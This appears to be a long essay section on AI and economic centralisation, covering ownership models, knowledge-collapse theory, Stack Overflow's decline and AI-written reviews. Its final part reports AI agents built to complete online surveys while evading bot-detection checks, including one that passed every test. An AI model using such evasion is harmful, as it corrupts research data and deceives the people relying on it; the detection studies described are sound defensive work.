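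The model concerns who should own the shops in, for example, a café chain with a headquarters and two managers. A contract can't specify how well a manager must get to know her neighbourhood, so each manager decides how much effort to put into it. Her decision depends on what she expects to receive when the parties divide the proceeds.

The model divides them using the Shapley value. Each party receives the average of what it adds on joining the business, taken over the six possible orders in which the three parties could join one at a time. The managers can't do business with each other without headquarters.

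Suppose some extra effort to learn local tastes adds $60 to what one café earns with headquarters' help. Two numbers then matter:

- α is the share of this gain that the manager could make with her café alone. Here it is 0.5, or $30.
- λ is how many times more valuable her effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together.

If the manager owns her café, she adds $30 in the half of the orders where she joins before headquarters, and $60 in the one order out of six where she joins right after it. That gives her 30/2 + 60/6 = $25. In the remaining orders she joins last and gets the same amount whoever owns the café, so those orders can be left out.

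If headquarters owns both cafés, a manager who joins before it has nothing to work with and adds nothing. When she joins right after it, her effort is worth λ times $60, because headquarters brings both cafés. She gets 60λ/6, or 10λ dollars. This exceeds $25 when λ is greater than 2.5. For any α, the condition is

λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés. Above the threshold, the managers do too, so central ownership produces more in total. Below the threshold, central ownership can still be better if headquarters' investment matters enough.

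Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's problem by supposing that only the manager can hold the local knowledge and that her café is useless without it. Owning the other café no longer helps headquarters when it deals with one manager, because the other manager holds the knowledge needed to run it. The manager gets $10 under central ownership and $25 if she owns the café, while headquarters has the same reason to invest either way. The managers should therefore own the cafés, which is Hayek's conclusion. If AI makes the knowledge transferable, headquarters can take over each café together with what its manager knows, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

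The second part of the model covers processing. Suppose there are N cafés but headquarters can process information from only K of them. For similar managers, central ownership is better when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten cafés and α = 0.5, the threshold falls quickly as headquarters' capacity grows:

| Cafés that headquarters can process (K) | λ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8.1 |
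| 5 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 1.6 |

Central ownership is sure to be worthwhile once coordination makes a manager's effort about eight times as valuable at the lowest capacity, or about 60% more valuable at the highest. The formula assumes that coordination multiplies the value of effort by the same λ no matter how many cafés headquarters combines. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. In a real chain, the gain might depend a lot on whether the cafés share a bakery.

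### Evidence from retail

American retailers began moving decisions to headquarters well before modern AI. In the 1980s the cookie chain Mrs. Fields installed a system that set when each shop should mix dough, which varieties it should bake and when it should hand out free samples. Its co-founder, Debbi Fields, said a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and its central managers decided what each store would stock.

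Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's wider figures show the same trend. Single-shop businesses' share of American retail sales and employment fell from about half in 1977 to about a third in 2007. The market share of the four largest retailers rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Across the private sector, firms that invest heavily in information technology have tended to grow larger.

Mrs. Fields and Walmart are decent evidence that computers help large chains, though chains also grew for other reasons, such as their power to bargain with suppliers. They are much weaker evidence that a planner could do without a market, because both firms relied even more on customers' choices when they displaced managers' judgement. Mrs. Fields took decisions away from shop managers, but customers still chose their own cookies, and the system forecast how many customers would come. Walmart's sales data records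 what shoppers chose.

In a newer experiment, Project Vend, Anthropic went further and let an AI model make all the important decisions for a small self-service shop in its San Francisco office. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the model failed to make a profit and made some comically bad choices, but they think a future version could do much better. That seems likely given how quickly AI has improved, but the shop still had customers who could refuse to buy.

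### Reasons to keep decisions local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig name several forces that could keep decisions local even with very capable AI:

- Some knowledge resists transfer. They mention reading a customer's expression, rare situations with little data and highly idiosyncratic preferences.
- Distance causes delay. A signal to Mars and back takes at least four minutes, so a rover has to decide some things by itself.
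- Laws may require human oversight or limit mergers and data sharing, and people may simply want a human judge or coach.

They expect the first two to matter for a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves. They also note that local decisions may work better in periods of turbulence or innovation. This exception is a problem for a planner that depends on old data, because its records are least reliable in those periods.

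The economist Avi Goldfarb thinks the same technology could instead favor decentralization. *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* points out that much of a franchise's tacit knowledge is at headquarters, in areas such as marketing and supply chains, while a manual already spells out many local decisions. If AI makes headquarters' knowledge transferable, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without joining a chain. AI may also let one person do the work of a department. Its use is spreading fast, and by late 2024, 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI.

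Brynjolfsson and Hitzig briefly allow for this, but argue that central ownership still has the advantage when coordination matters a lot. Their model can't settle the dispute, because the answer depends on whose knowledge AI copies first and who can afford to use it. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of one firm supports conclusions about Hayek and socialism. That doubt is fair, because headquarters in the model never has to work out the price of a good such as flour.

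Independent owners might not produce independent signals, either. In a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu warned that a large share of humanity could end up getting its information from the same AI model. If a thousand restaurants rely on one model's forecasts, they may all stop serving the same dish, and none will find out that people still wanted it.

### Who learns next year's tastes

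Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model covers one round of learning and selling. The discussion below infers from their formulas what might happen to the café in the next year. They make two of the points themselves: a manager has less reason to study local tastes if headquarters owns the café and her knowledge can't be transferred, and centralisation may weaken people's incentives to develop their skills.

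Suppose AI copies everything the manager knows about her customers, and headquarters takes over the café. The following year a nearby office closes and students move into the building. Somebody has to notice that the customers now want cheap lunches and late opening hours. If this new knowledge starts out in the manager's head and can't be moved straight away, she gets $10 for learning it, compared with $25 if she owned the café. If AI immediately captures what she learns, she gets 10λ dollars, which is more than $25 only if λ is above 2.5. If headquarters doesn't process information from her café, she loses even that part of her reward.

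AI could therefore transfer the old knowledge while weakening the reason to acquire new knowledge. Acemoglu has also modelled how people who rely on AI advice put less effort into learning. The chain gains from the transfer once, but it may lose something every time the neighbourhood changes. Its results would probably look excellent at first, because the copied knowledge would still be up to date.

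This doesn't always happen. When λ is above the threshold and AI can transfer the new knowledge, central ownership gives the manager more reason to learn, because headquarters can use her discoveries in a better coordinated business. It also gives headquarters more reason to learn for itself, and headquarters might spot the students in its sales data before the manager does. But that depends on the students choosing their own lunches. If an AI assistant orders for them, the sales data reflects the assistant's predictions of what students like.

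The chain might also pay its managers for learning. The model assumes that contracts can't cover such effort, but AI could make it easier to observe, for example by checking how often a manager tries new dishes and what she reports about them. A bonus like this would work best for questions headquarters already knows to ask, such as how late students want to eat. It would do less to reward a manager for noticing something headquarters had never thought to look for.

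## When AI advice reduces the effort that builds shared knowledge

When a café manager works out that students want cheap lunches, another café may copy her menu and a supplier may notice which sandwiches sell. Both benefit from her discovery without paying her for it. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of such unpaid contributions. In the model, AI advice can improve everybody's decisions today and still leave the community knowing less in the long run.

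### One effort, two signals

The model separates general knowledge, which is useful to a whole community, from knowledge about one person's situation. A doctor, for example, needs to understand a disease and also know the patient's symptoms. In the model, knowing the symptoms is worth nothing by itself, because a doctor who doesn't understand the disease can't treat it.

People learn by making an effort, and that effort produces two signals. A programmer who spends an afternoon tracking down a bug learns what is wrong with her own program and something about the software library that caused the trouble. If she publicly describes what she learned about the library, other programmers can use it. In the model, everyone's small public signals add up to a stock of general knowledge that the next group of people inherits.

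The programmer puts in only as much effort as her own program justifies. Her public contribution is one among millions and brings her almost no benefit, so she ignores it. If an AI assistant can tell her what is wrong with her program, she has less reason to spend the afternoon on it. Her choice is sensible and her program works, but she no longer produces the public signal, and advice about her program doesn't replace it.

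General knowledge, unlike AI advice, encourages effort. A programmer who understands the library can make better use of details about her own program, so she gains more from finding them out. When general knowledge shrinks, people gain less from effort and put in less, so general knowledge shrinks further.

Shopping can work the same way. A shopper who tries fennel finds out whether she likes it, and her purchase helps the shop learn whether fennel is worth stocking. An assistant that already knew her tastes would spare her the experiment. The model favors AI by assuming that AI advice about each person would stay equally accurate even if everyone stopped making an effort. A planner that had learned people's tastes from their own shopping would probably become less accurate in that case.

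### How uncertainty grows when people contribute less

One equation describes how general knowledge changes from one period to the next:

V(t+1) = 1 / (1/V(t) + s) + Σ²

V(t) is the community's uncertainty about the general state of the world in period t, measured as a variance. The information people add during the period, s, lowers the uncertainty. Then the world changes a little as new diseases appear or programmers release new software, and this drift adds Σ² to the uncertainty.

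Suppose Σ² = 1 and s = 2. If uncertainty starts at 1.37, new information cuts it to 0.37 each period and drift brings it back to 1.37. Suppose AI advice then leads people to make much less effort, and s falls to 0.1. Uncertainty rises to 2.20 in the next period, then to 2.80 and 3.19, and eventually settles at 3.70. If s falls to zero, uncertainty grows by 1 every period.

In the model, a person's guess about the general state succeeds if it is within one unit of the truth. The table shows how often guesses would succeed once uncertainty has settled.

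| Information added each period (s) | Uncertainty settles at | Chance of a successful guess |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.37 | 61% |
| 1 | 1.62 | 57% |
| 0.1 | 3.70 | 40% |
| 0.02 | 7.59 | 28% |
| 0 | never settles | falls towards zero |

Losing half of the contributions does fairly little harm, but losing 99% cuts the success rate by more than half. A community that was barely harmed by early losses could therefore badly underestimate the harm from later ones.

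### When general knowledge collapses

The table treats s as fixed, but in the full model people choose their effort depending on how much the community knows. Whether knowledge can disappear altogether depends mainly on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1%. Acemoglu and colleagues found that the critical value is 4.

This number comes from comparing the effort needed to maintain general knowledge with the effort people actually make, when that knowledge is already scarce. If knowledge, measured by 1/V, halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to about a quarter. The effort people make also falls, by an amount that depends on the elasticity. With an elasticity of 6, it falls to an eighth, which is too little, so knowledge keeps shrinking towards zero. With an elasticity of 2, it only halves, which is more than enough, so knowledge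 recovers.

Above an elasticity of 4, a community may keep its general knowledge if it starts with enough, but otherwise loses it all. More accurate AI raises the amount the community needs to start with. Beyond a certain accuracy, general knowledge falls to zero no matter how much the community starts with, and the change at that point is abrupt.

An elasticity above 4 is high. At 4, a 10% cut in the reward for effort would reduce effort by about a third. The critical elasticity is higher if the public information people produce falls less sharply than their effort. In an extension of the model, it rises to 8 if halving effort reduces that information by only 29%.

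Below the critical value, general knowledge always recovers to a positive level, but more accurate AI lowers that level. Under a technical condition on how much people know about their own circumstances beforehand, welfare first rises with AI accuracy and then falls. As the AI approaches perfect accuracy, welfare falls to zero even at low elasticities. This result comes from the assumption that knowledge of one's own circumstances is worthless without general knowledge, just as a perfect description of a patient would be useless if nobody understood diseases.

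### Limiting the accuracy of AI advice

A regulator in the model can prevent collapse by adding random noise to the AI's recommendations. In the high-elasticity case, the best policy is to first suppress AI advice completely, so that people have to learn for themselves and rebuild general knowledge, and then allow it again with a permanent cap on its accuracy. If the community already has enough knowledge, the regulator can start with the cap.

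The cap would be hard to choose. In a very large community with an elasticity above 4, the best accuracy is more than 80% of the level that causes complete collapse. With an elasticity of 5, for example, it is 83%. A regulator that overestimated the collapse level by a quarter and set the cap at 83% of its estimate would cause the collapse it was trying to prevent.

The model also supports improving how people share what they learn, for example through well-kept public archives, which is a safer remedy than making AI worse. In the model, better sharing always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely, because each hour of effort adds more to general knowledge.

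### Five objections

In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (July 2026), Kallel and El Louadi appraise the model. They accept that people have too little reason to contribute to shared knowledge and that AI could make this worse, but raise five objections to the rest of the model.

Kallel and El Louadi's most practical complaint is that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort, which probably varies a lot. Doctors and engineers have to keep learning because of licences, liability and reputation, while someone who writes up software bugs in her spare time can stop. The model therefore can't predict a collapse in any field until someone measures how people there respond. They suggest comparing teams that receive AI assistants at different times, and tracking both what team members share in public and how much work they finish.

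They also object that the model fixes its two categories of knowledge in advance. AI may make new skills valuable, such as judging whether an AI's answer is right, and a model that counts only the old skills would overstate the loss. This is plausible, although someone who never learned how a library works may struggle to judge advice about it.

The historical objection is weaker. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates worries that writing will make people forgetful, and Kallel and El Louadi point out that later alarms about printing and the internet also proved exaggerated. But writing and printing mainly helped people store and share knowledge, and in the model, better sharing helps, so their success is not evidence against the model. Kallel and El Louadi also note that AI differs from these tools because it can replace a person's reasoning.

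Another objection is that limiting AI accuracy is politically difficult, since no company wants to make its own product less accurate and a country that did so alone would fall behind. Limits within one profession might be more feasible. This political difficulty is a good reason to prefer better sharing as a remedy, but it doesn't affect whether the problem exists.

The remaining objection, and the most direct challenge to the mechanism of collapse, is that AI can produce general knowledge itself. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures any biologist can use. AI could also help people contribute more, for example by turning a programmer's private fix into public documentation.

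Kallel and El Louadi list observations that would count against the model. People might spend the effort AI saves them on harder problems and share what they find, or AI might add as much general knowledge as it displaces. It would also count against the model if AI advice did not get worse in fields where people had stopped contributing. That last test applies to their own simplified version, in which AI depends on the shared stock of knowledge. In the original model, people become less able to use the advice, but the advice itself never gets worse.

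### Proofs, programs and wants

Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipated the objection about AI's own contributions. In one extension, AI produces synthetic data, which adds information to the general stock without any human effort. If the synthetic data contribute an amount m each period, the equation becomes

V(t+1) = 1 / (1/V(t) + s + m) + Σ²

With no human contributions, uncertainty settles at 3.70 when m = 0.1, instead of growing without limit. When m = 2, it settles at 1.37, the same level as when people supplied everything. More accurate advice still reduces human effort in this version, but complete collapse is impossible. How much people's withdrawal matters depends on the size of m.

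In mathematics, m is clearly not zero. On November 20, 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, found with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge says in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he guided the approach, so the proof took some human effort. Anthropic says Claude had found the core of its 3-SAT algorithm in October without any human effort. Both results are general knowledge that every mathematician can now use.

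A proof checker can reject a wrong proof without human judgment. An AI system can therefore make a thousand attempts, discard 999 and learn from the one that works. Acemoglu and colleagues give board games and the search for faster algorithms as further examples. Theorems also stay true, which in the equation means Σ² = 0. If everyone stopped doing mathematics, the uncertainty would stay the same, as long as people kept the proofs and could still read them.

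People's preferences have neither of these advantages. To find out whether a shopper likes fennel, someone has to let her taste it or choose it, and her answer may be different next year. An AI system can generate a million guesses about her tastes, but it needs some response from her to rule out the wrong ones.

Much of what a planner needs to know lies between these cases. Running a program shows whether it crashes, but not whether customers wanted the new feature. Sensors can measure how much steel a machine uses, while testing a medicine takes patients and time. An AI planner could probably learn much about production methods on its own if it had the resources to run the experiments. Barone and Hayek both thought planners would struggle to find the cheapest methods, and AI weakens that argument more than it weakens the case for letting people choose what to consume.

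### One AI aggregator or many local ones

How AI combines people's knowledge also matters. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies people who form beliefs by averaging what their contacts believe. An AI aggregator trains on a weighted average of everyone's beliefs and feeds the result back to them. They partly adopt it, and their new beliefs become the aggregator's next training data.

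In a community split into two groups that mostly talk among themselves, the larger group already has too much influence. An aggregator that updates quickly can amplify that influence because it trains on beliefs it has just shaped. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that above a certain updating speed, practically no choice of training weights improves learning across the full range of communities they considered, while below that speed some choices do.

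This seems to conflict with what Instacart's engineers did in March 2020, when they trained on a shorter span of data and updated their predictions more often. But in this model, the fact people are trying to learn never changes and nobody receives new information after the start, so the model includes the downside of updating quickly and leaves out the main benefit. Instacart's delivery workers were also reporting what was on the shelves, which the company's predictions couldn't change.

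Comparing one aggregator with several is more useful for designing a planner. Suppose a town has fishers, who know about fish stocks, and farmers, who know about soil. A local aggregator for each topic trains only on the group that knows about it. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that such local aggregators improve learning on every topic compared with having no aggregator, and that replacing them with a single global one worsens learning on at least one topic.

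The table applies their formulas to an invented town in which fishers outnumber farmers two to one and people are five times as likely to have contacts in their own trade as in the other. It shows how far the town's final belief moves from complete ignorance toward what the informed group knows.

| Arrangement | Fish stocks | Soil |
|---|---|---|
| No aggregator | 76% | 24% |
| One global aggregator, equal weight on each group | 57% | 43% |
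| Two local aggregators | 93% | 74% |

The global aggregator does badly because each group's influence is the same on both topics. If fishers have 57% of the influence on beliefs about fish, they also have 57% on beliefs about soil, a topic they know nothing about. Raising their weight would improve beliefs about fish but worsen beliefs about soil by the same amount.

A real AI system can avoid this if it learns to rely on farmers for questions about soil. The theorem is therefore an argument against using one set of weights for everything, which a single large model doesn't have to do. But the model would need to identify who is well informed about what, and that becomes harder when everyone's answers come from the same AI.

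### How many people stopped contributing to Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers ask and answer questions in public. Most people who ask want to fix their own programs, and the archive that others can search is a by-product. This closely resembles the situation in the knowledge-collapse model, and the site has good records.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared weekly posts on Stack Overflow with those on four similar sites from January 2022 to May 2023, a period that includes ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022. Two of the comparison sites were for mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. The other two were in Russian and Chinese, for programmers in countries where OpenAI didn't officially offer ChatGPT. If people had lost interest in technical forums in general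 for some other reason, posts should have fallen on all five sites.

Posts on Stack Overflow fell relative to the comparison sites by an average of 15% over the six months after ChatGPT's release, and by about 25% by the end of that period. The true effect may have been larger, since some people on the comparison sites surely used ChatGPT too. The 15% and 25% figures combine questions and answers. Questions alone fell by an average of 10%, and the statistical evidence for that drop is weaker.

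Posts fell more for widely used programming languages, which ChatGPT had more data to learn from. This supports the idea that people asked AI instead of posting. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) similarly found a large overall decline but no significant change in the number of questions on some topics. It also found that AI models did worse on questions about particular frameworks and libraries than on general questions about a language.

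The decline since then has been far larger. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reports these totals from the site's public database:

| Year | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| 2026, January to July | 12,322 |

Programmers asked 1,076 questions in June 2026 and 1,442 in July, compared with 207,204 in March 2014, the record month. *The Ghost Town Graph* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post apparently written by an AI, puts the number below 1,000 a month by late October, but the July count is more reliable.

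A widely repeated figure of 321 Stack Overflow questions for January 2026 is wrong because it covers only the first days of the month. The full month had 2,910. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero*, posted on January 5, gave the monthly volume as about 300. Counts also shrink later as people delete questions. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* reported 3,862 questions for December 2025, but by August 2026 the database showed 3,314 for that month.

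### The decline before ChatGPT

As the table shows, Stack Overflow was losing questions long before ChatGPT. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025) describes low user retention and falling contributions as existing problems that ChatGPT made worse. Many users also found the site unwelcoming. In a sample of 968 posts by new users, 49% had problems such as moderators closing the question or nobody replying. Poleg adds in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that the later decline shouldn't be attributed entirely to AI, because moderators went on strike in 2023 and the site changed its rules on AI content.

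The earlier trend can't explain most of the drop, though. Questions fell by about 15% a year between 2020 and 2022. If they had kept falling at that rate, programmers would have asked about 820,000 in 2025, more than seven times the actual number. Some of the remaining gap may come from the site's decline reinforcing itself, since questions get slower answers on a forum with fewer people. Comparisons like del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' can't separate these causes after 2023, because good AI models soon became available in Russia and China, and models also improved at mathematics.

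Other communities held up better, at least at first. Boston University's *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (2025) summarises a study by Burtch, Lee and Chen, who found no decline in Reddit's communities for software developers. They suggest social ties protected them. In the knowledge-collapse model, this would mean that people who also come to socialise have a reason to contribute that AI advice doesn't remove.

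Some of the missing questions may also have moved to places where nobody can count them, including private chats with AI systems. The companies that own those chats could still learn from them, but other programmers can't read them. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) reports that the site's senior vice president of community complained in October 2026 that critics confuse a change in how people reach knowledge with its disappearance. This is fair for the existing archive, since its roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers are still there, but they can't cover a library that someone releases next year.

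### Which questions and which people left

The move to AI was not limited to beginners, whose questions the public archive might have lost without much harm. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts by first-time users fell by about 8%, compared with about a fifth for users with between one and 100 earlier posts and 15% for experts. They also found no significant change in the votes that posts received, although a change would be expected if mainly bad questions had disappeared.

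Simin Li and Neha Sharma reached a more hopeful conclusion by analysing the topics of about 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023, according to Knowledge at Wharton. After ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, or about 10,700 a month, while novel questions rose by 3.9%, or about 1,700 a month. Seven months after the release, novel questions made up 40.9% of all posts, the highest share since 2020. Li and Sharma call this selective substitution, because people used AI for familiar problems but still asked each other about unfamiliar ones.

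Their definition of novelty is loose, however. Users label each question with tags, such as the name of a language or a tool, and a question counts as novel if its tags have never appeared together before. The reported changes imply that programmers were already asking about 43,000 novel questions a month before ChatGPT, around 35% of the total. That seems too many to all be new problems. A routine question about sorting a list could count as novel because the user happened to add an unusual pair of tags.

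Selective substitution may describe the first year well, but most of the novel questions have since disappeared from the site too. Even if all 1,442 questions asked in July 2026 were novel, they would be only about 3% of the monthly number of novel questions that Li and Sharma's figures imply for 2023.

Experts may have left for a different reason. InfrastructureNews (2026) reports that Kenny Ching, a researcher at the University of Auckland, found high-reputation Stack Overflow users withdrawing faster starting in 2022. According to TechRadar's *Quality decays exponentially following AI arrival*, Ching attributes this to "signal compression". When anyone can produce an expert-looking answer with AI, readers can no longer tell who the experts are, and experts get less recognition for their work.

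ChatGPT was available for only one month of 2022, so if experts began leaving earlier that year, something else probably started it. Still, Ching's idea adds a motive that the knowledge-collapse model leaves out. People in the model get no reward for their public contributions, while many experts on Stack Overflow answered questions partly to build a reputation. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that experienced and expert users cut their answers more than their questions, and they suggest that a smaller audience made answering less rewarding. An AI system could therefore reduce experts' contributions without advising the experts themselves.

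Wikipedia provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In their paper on knowledge collapse, Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lyu and co-authors, who found that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute for it. PPC Land reports that human visits to Wikipedia fell by 8% in a year, although total visits rose because of automated crawlers. Losing readers could make articles worse, because volunteers usually start as readers and fewer people would be there to notice errors.

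### What routine questions are worth

A programmer who asks how to sort a list in Python adds almost nothing to public knowledge about sorting, so Stack Overflow's archive loses very little if AI answers a thousand such questions in private. But Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite an estimate that exact duplicates make up only about 3% of Stack Overflow posts.

Routine questions carry information about the people who ask them. If 500 programmers ask in one week how to install the same library, its developers learn that their instructions are bad and how many people are trying to use it. The first question reveals the problem, and the repeats show how much it matters. Similarly, the millionth purchase of milk helps a dairy judge how much to make, even though it teaches the dairy nothing about making milk. An AI planner that kept only the novel questions and unusual purchases would lose the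 counts it needs to decide what to produce.

Routine questions also kept the site active enough for difficult ones to get answered. Sharma notes that routine questions generated most of the site's traffic. An expert who came to answer an easy question could stay for a harder one, and a beginner who got help might answer someone else's question a year later.

These counts show that s, the information people add in public, fell sharply on one site, but not that V, the uncertainty, rose or that programmers now know less. AI systems became much better at programming over the same years, partly because they can run code and read its documentation. Programming is one of the easier subjects for AI to learn about without people's help, so this example probably makes the loss of human contributions look less serious than it would be for people's tastes.

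## Reviews, ratings and human judgments that AI writes or shapes

Stack Overflow's losses were easy to see because its question count fell. Losses in reviews, ratings and survey answers may be harder to see, because AI can keep producing them after people stop.

### AI-written reviews

Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, checked 30,000 front-page reviews of 500 of Amazon's best-selling products and flagged about 3% as AI-written, according to its *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*. TechRadar's *I'm an AI expert and here's why fake AI reviews are going*, which seems to describe the same study, puts the share at just over 5% in some categories and 1.7% for garden products. AI text is much more common on the web as a whole. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote or helped write about 35% of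 the new English-language pages the Internet Archive was saving by mid-2025.

A flagged share can differ from the true share, because detectors miss some AI text and wrongly flag some human text. A standard correction is

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written reviews and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If it flags 3% of all reviews, AI wrote about 2.2% of them, and people wrote about a third of the flagged reviews. If it instead wrongly flagged 3% of human reviews, it would flag 3% of all reviews even if AI had written none of them. Estimates this low depend heavily on the false alarm rate, and a rate measured on long articles may not hold for reviews. Pangram advertises that its detector works on texts as short as 75 words, but many reviews are shorter.

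Human readers can't reliably identify AI-written or fake reviews. ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* cites research by Yale professor Balázs Kovács, who found that people couldn't tell AI-written reviews from human ones. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) tested people and language models on fake product reviews and concluded that neither could distinguish them from real ones.

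*The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) studies the problem without classifying individual reviews. It uses 13.8 million reviews from Trustpilot, a site where customers rate businesses, and looks at the days after OpenAI released a model or cut its prices in 2023 and 2024. Trustpilot marks a review as verified if it can link the review to a real transaction or experience. If companies use AI to fake reviews, better AI should mainly affect the unverified ones.

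In the week after AI companies released new models or cut prices, unverified ratings fell relative to verified ones, with more one-star and fewer five-star reviews. New models caused most of the change, and price cuts had little effect. Lerman and colleagues suggest that firms were using AI to attack competitors. But they acknowledge that Trustpilot, which removes about 6% of reviews as fake, may be better at catching firms that praise themselves. Their method also measures only changes around each event, so it can't show what share of reviews AI wrote.

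According to TechRadar, 74% of the AI-written reviews on Amazon gave five stars, compared with 56% of other reviews. The two results can both be right, because a detector flags honest customers who used AI to improve their wording, while Lerman and colleagues' method mostly picks up sudden changes in unverified reviews. Amazon's figures also suggest that checking purchases isn't enough, since 93% of the suspected AI reviews came from verified buyers. If verified reviewers on Trustpilot use AI too, the comparison there probably understates AI's effect.

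### When the opinion is still human

An AI-written review may still report a real opinion. *Bazaarvoice finds AI review use fuels shopper mistrust* (Williams, 2026) describes a Bazaarvoice survey in which 23% of consumers said they used AI to write reviews. Among those who used outside tools such as ChatGPT, 83% said they wrote the full review themselves first, according to Agile Brand Guide's *Bazaarvoice Research Finds Consumers Are Using AI to Help Edit Reviews*. Some people may not admit that AI wrote their whole review, and Bazaarvoice, which sells review software, benefits if people trust reviews. Still, a customer who writes that her boots leaked after a month and asks ChatGPT to fix the grammar gives the planner the information it needs, unlike someone paid to praise boots she has never worn, even if that person writes without AI.

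Editing can nevertheless remove useful detail. *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (2026) warns that AI-assisted reviews could make it harder for a recommender to learn a customer's preferences. One customer might write "fine" about products she loves, while another uses it for products he will never buy again. A recommender could learn this difference from their past reviews, but perhaps not if AI has rewritten both comments as the same positive paragraph.

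AI use also affects how readers judge reviews. In Knight, Bart and Yang (2025), readers perceived Yelp and Amazon reviews with detected AI use as lower in quality. Telling readers that AI had written a review had a similar effect, whether or not it was true. A planner that gives more weight to reviews readers like may therefore be measuring readers' suspicion of AI as well as the reviews' usefulness.

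Many shops now show an AI summary above their customer reviews, and it is unclear whether this makes customers write fewer reviews. On Stack Overflow, experienced users cut back on answering, possibly because their audience had shrunk, and reviewers might react the same way if most shoppers read only the summary. A summary could also change what reviewers write. If customers read that a blender is noisy before they use it, some will notice a noise they would otherwise have ignored, and their complaints will seem to confirm the summary.

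This matters because a planner learns less from opinions that share an influence. For n reviews, where the errors in any two have a correlation of ρ,

equivalent number of independent reviews = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

With a correlation of only 0.05 between reviews, 1,000 reviews give about as much information as 20 independent ones, and a million more would not raise that number above 20. Yet the average rating would look extremely precise to anyone who assumed that the reviewers had judged independently.

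### Paid answers in online surveys

A planner that no longer trusts reviews could pay people for their opinions instead. But people who are paid by the task can earn more by letting AI do the work. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky and co-authors estimated that 33–46% of the crowd workers on one summarising task had used a language model. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* later described a pilot study on Prolific, a platform for recruiting survey participants. On a page with an open-ended question, 45% of participants tried to copy or paste text, which suggests that they used AI but doesn't prove it.

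An AI agent can also take a survey without human help. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) presents one that gave coherent answers and evaded checks designed to catch it. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer comes from a person.

*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) argues that passing the checks in one survey is much easier than operating unnoticed on a platform. An agent would need an account with a believable history, and platforms look for suspicious patterns across many surveys. Rothschild and colleagues also complain that Westwood withheld his code, so nobody can reproduce his results. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but their distinction is useful. Westwood showed that an agent can complete a survey, but this result doesn't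 show how many agents are doing so.

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave twelve tests for detecting AI agents to 211 people in person, several kinds of AI agent, and participants on seven platforms. Five of the tests worked well, including ones that detected unnatural typing and agents that followed instructions hidden from human readers. Only 2.4% of the people tested in person failed any of the five, while every commercial agent given simple instructions failed at least one.

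On the platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% among Amazon Mechanical Turk workers recruited through CloudResearch. If the tests catch every agent, correcting for false alarms lowers these figures to about 4% and 40%. The difference between Prolific's rate and the in-person group's could be due to chance. A planner that pays for opinions can therefore still get mostly human answers if it chooses the platform carefully. But Zhang and colleagues warn that their tests may miss people who use AI only to improve their own answers.

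One agent did avoid detection. Its designer knew the tests and could practise on them, and the final version passed all four that it attempted. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1, so it would lose money for anyone who only wanted the fee. But the planner's surveys would also attract people who care about the result. A food company might find the expense worthwhile if a few thousand fake answers could lead the planner to order its yoghurt for a whole country.

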